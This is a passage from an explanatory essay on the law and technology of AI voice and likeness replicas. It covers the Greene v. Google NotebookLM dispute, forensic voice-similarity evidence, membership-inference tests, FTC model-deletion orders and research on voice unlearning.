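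Heirs can reply that a film-maker who can't get a replica can hire an actor. Audiences have accepted actors as presidents and singers for a century without mistaking them for the original. This reply answers most of the objection for drama, but it is less convincing for a documentary-maker who wants to restore a damaged recording of a speech.

Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects realistic replicas. In 2001 California's highest court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a drawing of the Three Stooges, a dead comedy trio, because he had added nothing significant of his own to their likenesses. Under that test, accuracy counts against a replica, although the film it appears in may add a lot of original material.

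Satire usually needs a recognisable target, so mocking a dead politician requires some resemblance. The Carlin special had a weaker claim to protection because it mostly used Carlin's voice to joke about other things. Viewers watched it for more of Carlin's comedy, the same thing his estate had for sale.

Replicas made for mourning are different because the audience may be one family. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reports that startups now build simulations from a dead person's emails, photographs and recordings. Jack Manning, who studies the subject at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost his sister more than ten years ago. His family spent years holding bake sales and runs to pay for a memorial project, and he thought technology could make remembering someone easier. A private replica doesn't deceive strangers or take an actor's job,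 so the law has little reason to forbid it if the dead person did not object. The risks fall mostly on the mourners, who may come to depend on a service that charges them to keep talking. Relatives can also disagree about whether the replica should exist.

### The living performers who lose the part

Working actors have the most to lose from replicas in new fiction and advertising. Young actors have always had to compete with established stars, but those stars eventually retired or died. US law lets heirs license a star's replica for decades, and if replicas continue to be cast, the best-known parts may never become available. The pay rules for replicas do not fix this, because the money goes to the dead actor's estate and not to the person who would otherwise have been cast.

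Producers still hire actors for some replicas. Guy Henry acted Cushing's part on set, and an actress, Vivien Keene, performed as Christie before AI gave her Christie's face and voice. But performing under someone else's identity does little to build a career, and a producer may later decide that software can supply the performance too.

Estates can answer that some audiences want only the original, and that a film with a famous replica may create jobs. This could be true of Kilmer's film, where the director had wanted him from the start. The argument is much weaker for a part that anyone could play. An employer that clones a dead trainer's voice for a safety video could hire a living narrator for a few hundred dollars, and only viewers who knew the trainer would miss the voice.

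## Proving that a voice was used, and undoing it

A right over a voice helps its holder only if they can show that someone else used the voice. Developers rarely say whose recordings they trained on, and two people can sound alike by chance. Even with proof, the damage can be hard to undo, because deleting a recording doesn't change a model already trained on it.

### Greene v. Google

David Greene hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade. In September 2024, Google gave its research tool NotebookLM a feature that turns documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. Journalists and users began telling Greene that the male host sounded like him, and he sued Google in a California state court in January 2026. The complaint, Boies Schiller Flexner's *Greene v. Google* (2026), alleges violations of his right of publicity under both California's statute and its judge-made law, along with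 unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

Google calls the allegations "baseless" and says it used a paid professional actor to create the voice, according to Neowin's *NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*.

In March Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his broadcasts, which copyright law governs. Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court in July. He wrote in the *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the claims concern the voice NotebookLM produces, not the recordings that went into it. He thought the claims were just like Bette Midler's, with AI in place of a human imitator. He did not rule on Google's request to dismiss the case. In October a state judge overruled Google's demurrer, Coats reports. A demurrer is an argument that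 a complaint would fail even if everything in it were true, so Greene still has to prove his account.

On Breyer's reading, Greene may not need to prove that Google trained on his voice, but the origin of Google's voice still matters. Midler's rule covers deliberate imitation, and the Midler court read the statute as covering a person's actual voice. Both publicity claims are weak if Google hired an actor who naturally talks like Greene and nobody involved had Greene in mind. The judge-made claim becomes much stronger if the casting notes asked for someone who sounded like Greene, even if no model trained on his programmes.

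### What a score of 53 to 60% measures

Greene consulted a forensic company, which the complaint does not name. The company used four speaker-recognition models to convert Greene's voice and the AI host's into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and compared them by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The four scores ran from 0.53 to 0.61. The company reported them as a confidence of 53–60% that Google had used Greene's voice to train its model, and its chief executive called this a "confident opinion".

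The scores measure how similar a program rates two voices. They are not probabilities, and they can't show whether a voice came from a model trained on Greene or from an actor who sounds like him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that a score above zero means the voices are similar. But the company got 0.24 and 0.34 when it compared Greene with another NPR host, so a score above zero proves little.

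The company also compared the AI host with several other NPR presenters, none of whom scored above 0.35. This helps Greene because it suggests that the AI host doesn't just have a generic public-radio voice. But the list leaves out the actor Google says it hired, who matters most. Greene's 0.6 would look like a coincidence if that actor's ordinary speech scored 0.8 against the AI host, but Google's explanation would be hard to believe if it could not produce an actor who scored higher than Greene.

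### How many innocent people would match

Suppose a voice test wrongly matches two different speakers once in 1,000 comparisons, and an AI voice could have come from any of 50,000 men who have recorded podcasts, audiobooks or radio programmes. The test would match about 50,000 × 0.001 = 50 men who were not the source. If the real source is also among the 50,000 and the test always matches him, there are about 51 matches. With no other evidence, each matched man has about a 2% chance of being the source.

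| Possible speakers | Expected innocent matches | Chance that a given match is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 2% |

A pool of 20 might consist of the actors who recorded for one company. The same score is therefore strong evidence that a narrator's voice was used if the narrator once worked for the developer, but weak evidence if the narrator had no connection to it. Lehrman and Sage could show that Lovo had paid for their recordings, so they hardly needed a forensic test.

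The way Greene came to suspect Google also makes his score less informative. People contacted him because the host sounded like him, so listeners had in effect already searched every broadcaster they knew for a match. A program that then finds a resemblance mostly confirms what they had noticed. Using four programs doesn't help much, because they all measure roughly the same thing.

### Records, contracts and disclosure

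The developer usually has the best evidence. Its download logs and file lists can show whether it copied a particular episode. If the dataset no longer includes speakers' names, an expert can compute an audio fingerprint of the plaintiff's recording and search the dataset for a match. In Greene's case, the actor's contract, the invoices and the raw studio recordings could quickly settle most of the dispute.

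Outsiders rarely see any of this without a court order. American courts can make each side hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. A plaintiff whose claims survive the first challenge is well placed to insist on it. A narrator who suspects misuse should write to the company early and ask it to keep its datasets, old model versions and casting notes. The company may even admit something in its reply, as Lovo did when the actors wrote to it.

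Some information is available without a lawsuit. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary need not name individual speakers. European workers have a right to see their personal data, and video game performers get usage reports under their union agreement.

### Asking the model itself

Researchers can sometimes use a membership test to tell from a model's output whether it was trained on a particular person's data. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one for text-to-speech models fine-tuned on a private set of voices.

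To test whether a model was trained on a person's voice, the tester takes a few clips of that person, three in most of the experiments. The tester gives the model each clip as a reference and has it speak the same words. A speaker-recognition program then compares the results with the originals. Any good cloning model will produce a resemblance, but one that trained on the speaker tends to come closer, because it has also picked up details such as accent and timbre.

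Testing for one specific recording is harder. The tester needs the exact recording and its transcript, and has to know which public model the developer started from. Cai and colleagues fine-tune their own copy of that model on other voices, so that they know what it trained on. They use this copy to train a small program to recognise memorised speech. They then stretch the suspect model's output to line up with the original recording and compare the two moment by moment. When a model has memorised a recording, its output reproduces more of the original's pauses and pitch changes.

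They tried both tests on three widely used models, fine-tuned on 3,000 or 5,000 clips of British and other English speakers. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a test gives a higher score to something the model trained on than to something it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. The speaker test had an AUC above 0.80 throughout and close to 1 in the best cases. The recording test had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, and still worked when separating recordings the model had trained on from others by the same speakers.

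These results are good enough to help an investigator decide where to look, but a score of 0.80 means the test ranks one pair in five in the wrong order. Cai and colleagues think it is better to measure how many genuine cases a test catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others, and a court should ask for that figure too. Even a 1% error rate would flag 500 out of 50,000 speakers whose voices were not used.

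The tests suit a narrator whose employer may have fine-tuned a voice model on old training videos better than they suit Greene. NotebookLM's users choose what the hosts discuss but can't supply a reference clip of Greene's voice for the host to copy, so his experts would probably need a court to give them access to the underlying model. If Google had used his programmes only as a tiny part of a huge general dataset, they would also have left a much fainter trace. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that such tests barely beat guessing on the general training data of text models.

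### What a court or a settlement can undo

| Remedy | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays for past use | The voice, unless the company also agrees to stop |
| Injunction (a court order to stop) | Ends the company's use of the voice | Copies held by people outside the case |
| Takedown | Removes a published clip | The model, which can make another |
| Deleting the recordings | Prevents more training on those files | Models that have already learned from them |
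| Deleting the model | Ends the company's use of that model | Copies that others downloaded, and finished clips |
| Retraining without the recordings | Removes their influence from the new model | The new model's general ability to clone voices |

Greene wants damages for every podcast that users have generated with the voice, but he is unlikely to get them. California's statute sets a minimum of $750, which would come to $750 million for a million podcasts. In 2008, however, a California appeals court held that a man was entitled to the $750 only once, although a company had put his name on about 14,000 certificates of authenticity without permission. Greene would do better to prove what a licence would have cost, or how much of Google's profit came from the voice. For performers with little market value, Illinois's fixed damages for voiceprints may be worth more than a publicity claim.

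Greene also asks the court to order Google to delete data related to him and to stop offering any product that relies on it. A judge could instead order Google only to give NotebookLM a different male host. That would end the resemblance and cost Google little, but it would not undo any training on Greene's programmes.

Takedown is quick when a platform cooperates. Since May 2026, federal law has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not cover an ordinary advertisement that uses a cloned voice. The NO FAKES Act would fill much of that gap.

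Settlements sometimes require the recordings to be deleted but not the model trained on them. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay book authors $1.5 billion, it also agreed to destroy the pirated copies it had downloaded, but it kept its models. A narrator negotiating a settlement should therefore ask for the deletion of the models as well as the recordings, along with the voice embeddings and any synthetic speech made from the recordings.

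### When regulators ordered companies to destroy models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has gone further than most private plaintiffs by getting companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, misled some customers about the feature and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos, the face measurements and the models it built with them. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted similar terms after its facial recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

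The closest case about voices is from 2023, when the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and ignoring parents' deletion requests. Amazon paid $25 million, had to delete certain recordings, and could not use them to train its algorithms.

These orders cover models as well as data because a company that deletes data it had no right to use loses little if it can keep the model built on that data. The orders have limits as precedents. All four companies settled, so no court had to decide how far the FTC's power extends, and the cases concerned consumers, not employees. Destroying a small face-recognition model is also a much lighter penalty than destroying a general speech model that cost millions of dollars and was trained on the voices of a hundred thousand other people.

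Whether the FTC will keep ordering companies to delete models is uncertain. In July 2025 the White House told it to review earlier orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order restricted what Rytr could sell but did not require it to delete a model, so the withdrawal does not end the practice, and the FTC's legal powers have not changed. But a worker can't sue under the FTC's statute and can't count on the agency to step in.

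### Teaching a model not to imitate someone

Even retraining a model from scratch without a person's recordings may not stop it from cloning that person's voice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, using a copy of Meta's VoiceBox speech model trained on 50,000 hours of audiobooks. They retrained it from scratch without the recordings of ten speakers. The new model cloned those ten almost as well as before, because it could imitate anyone from a short sample.

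They then tried a different approach, which they call teacher-guided unlearning:

1. They keep an unchanged copy of the original model, the "teacher".
2. They give the teacher a text with no voice sample, so it reads the text in a random voice.
3. They give the model a sample of a forgotten speaker with the same text, and adjust its parameters to bring its speech closer to the teacher's random voice.
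4. They also continue the ordinary training on everyone else's recordings, so that the model can still clone other people.

The random voice matters. If the model always answered with the speaker's own voice at a lower pitch, anyone could raise the pitch again.

| Model | Similarity to the ten forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
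| After unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |

A score of 0.169 is about what two different people's voices get. Human listeners' average rating of the similarity to the forgotten speakers also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28. Clones of other people were only 2.8% less similar to the real voice, and a speech-recognition program got 2.5% of the words wrong, compared with 2.1% before. The method also worked on a speaker whose recordings had never been in the training data, so a developer could offer it to anyone who doesn't want to be cloned.

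Unlearning a voice, however, requires giving the model recordings of it. Each of the ten speakers had about 20 minutes of audio, most of which was used for the unlearning. A narrator who wants a company to stop using their recordings would have to let it use them once more, and the company might need to keep a sample to check that their voice has also been removed from the next version of the model.

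Kim and colleagues warn that protecting one person could restrict others with similar voices. A patient who wants to clone their own voice before throat surgery might be unable to, because the model was trained not to copy a stranger who sounds like them. The risk probably grows with the number of requests. The experiments covered at most ten speakers, but a large company might receive requests from thousands.

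Unlearning also does nothing to copies of the original model that people have already downloaded. Someone who has the altered model could probably fine-tune it on the narrator's recordings and get the voice back. Even if the model no longer produces the voice, it may still retain some of what it learned from the recordings, so unlearning addresses a complaint about imitation much better than one about unauthorised training.

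### What withdrawing consent can achieve

A narrator's withdrawal can work completely if it comes before training. The company removes the narrator's files, transcripts and voice measurements from the dataset and tells anyone it has shared them with to do the same. In Europe, the company usually has to do this if it relied on consent, but an American narrator who has signed a binding licence can usually withdraw only if the licence allows it.

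How far a company can undo training on a narrator's voice depends on the kind of model. It can delete a voice model fine-tuned on one narrator and lose nothing else. With a general model, it can delete the recordings, leave them out of the next version and block attempts to clone the narrator, but it will rarely retrain the current version for one person. Under European law, withdrawing consent does not make the earlier training unlawful. A narrator who never validly agreed therefore has a stronger position than one who has changed their mind, and should say in the first letter that they never validly agreed, instead of only asking to withdraw consent.

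Withdrawing a voice is harder once the model has been released. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can switch off the voice for every customer at once. It can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and the audio that customers have already made stays wherever they put it. A contract can require the company to tell its customers that the narrator has withdrawn consent and make them stop using the voice, but it doesn't bind strangers who have a copy of the model. The narrator would have to find each new clip and pursue whoever published it.
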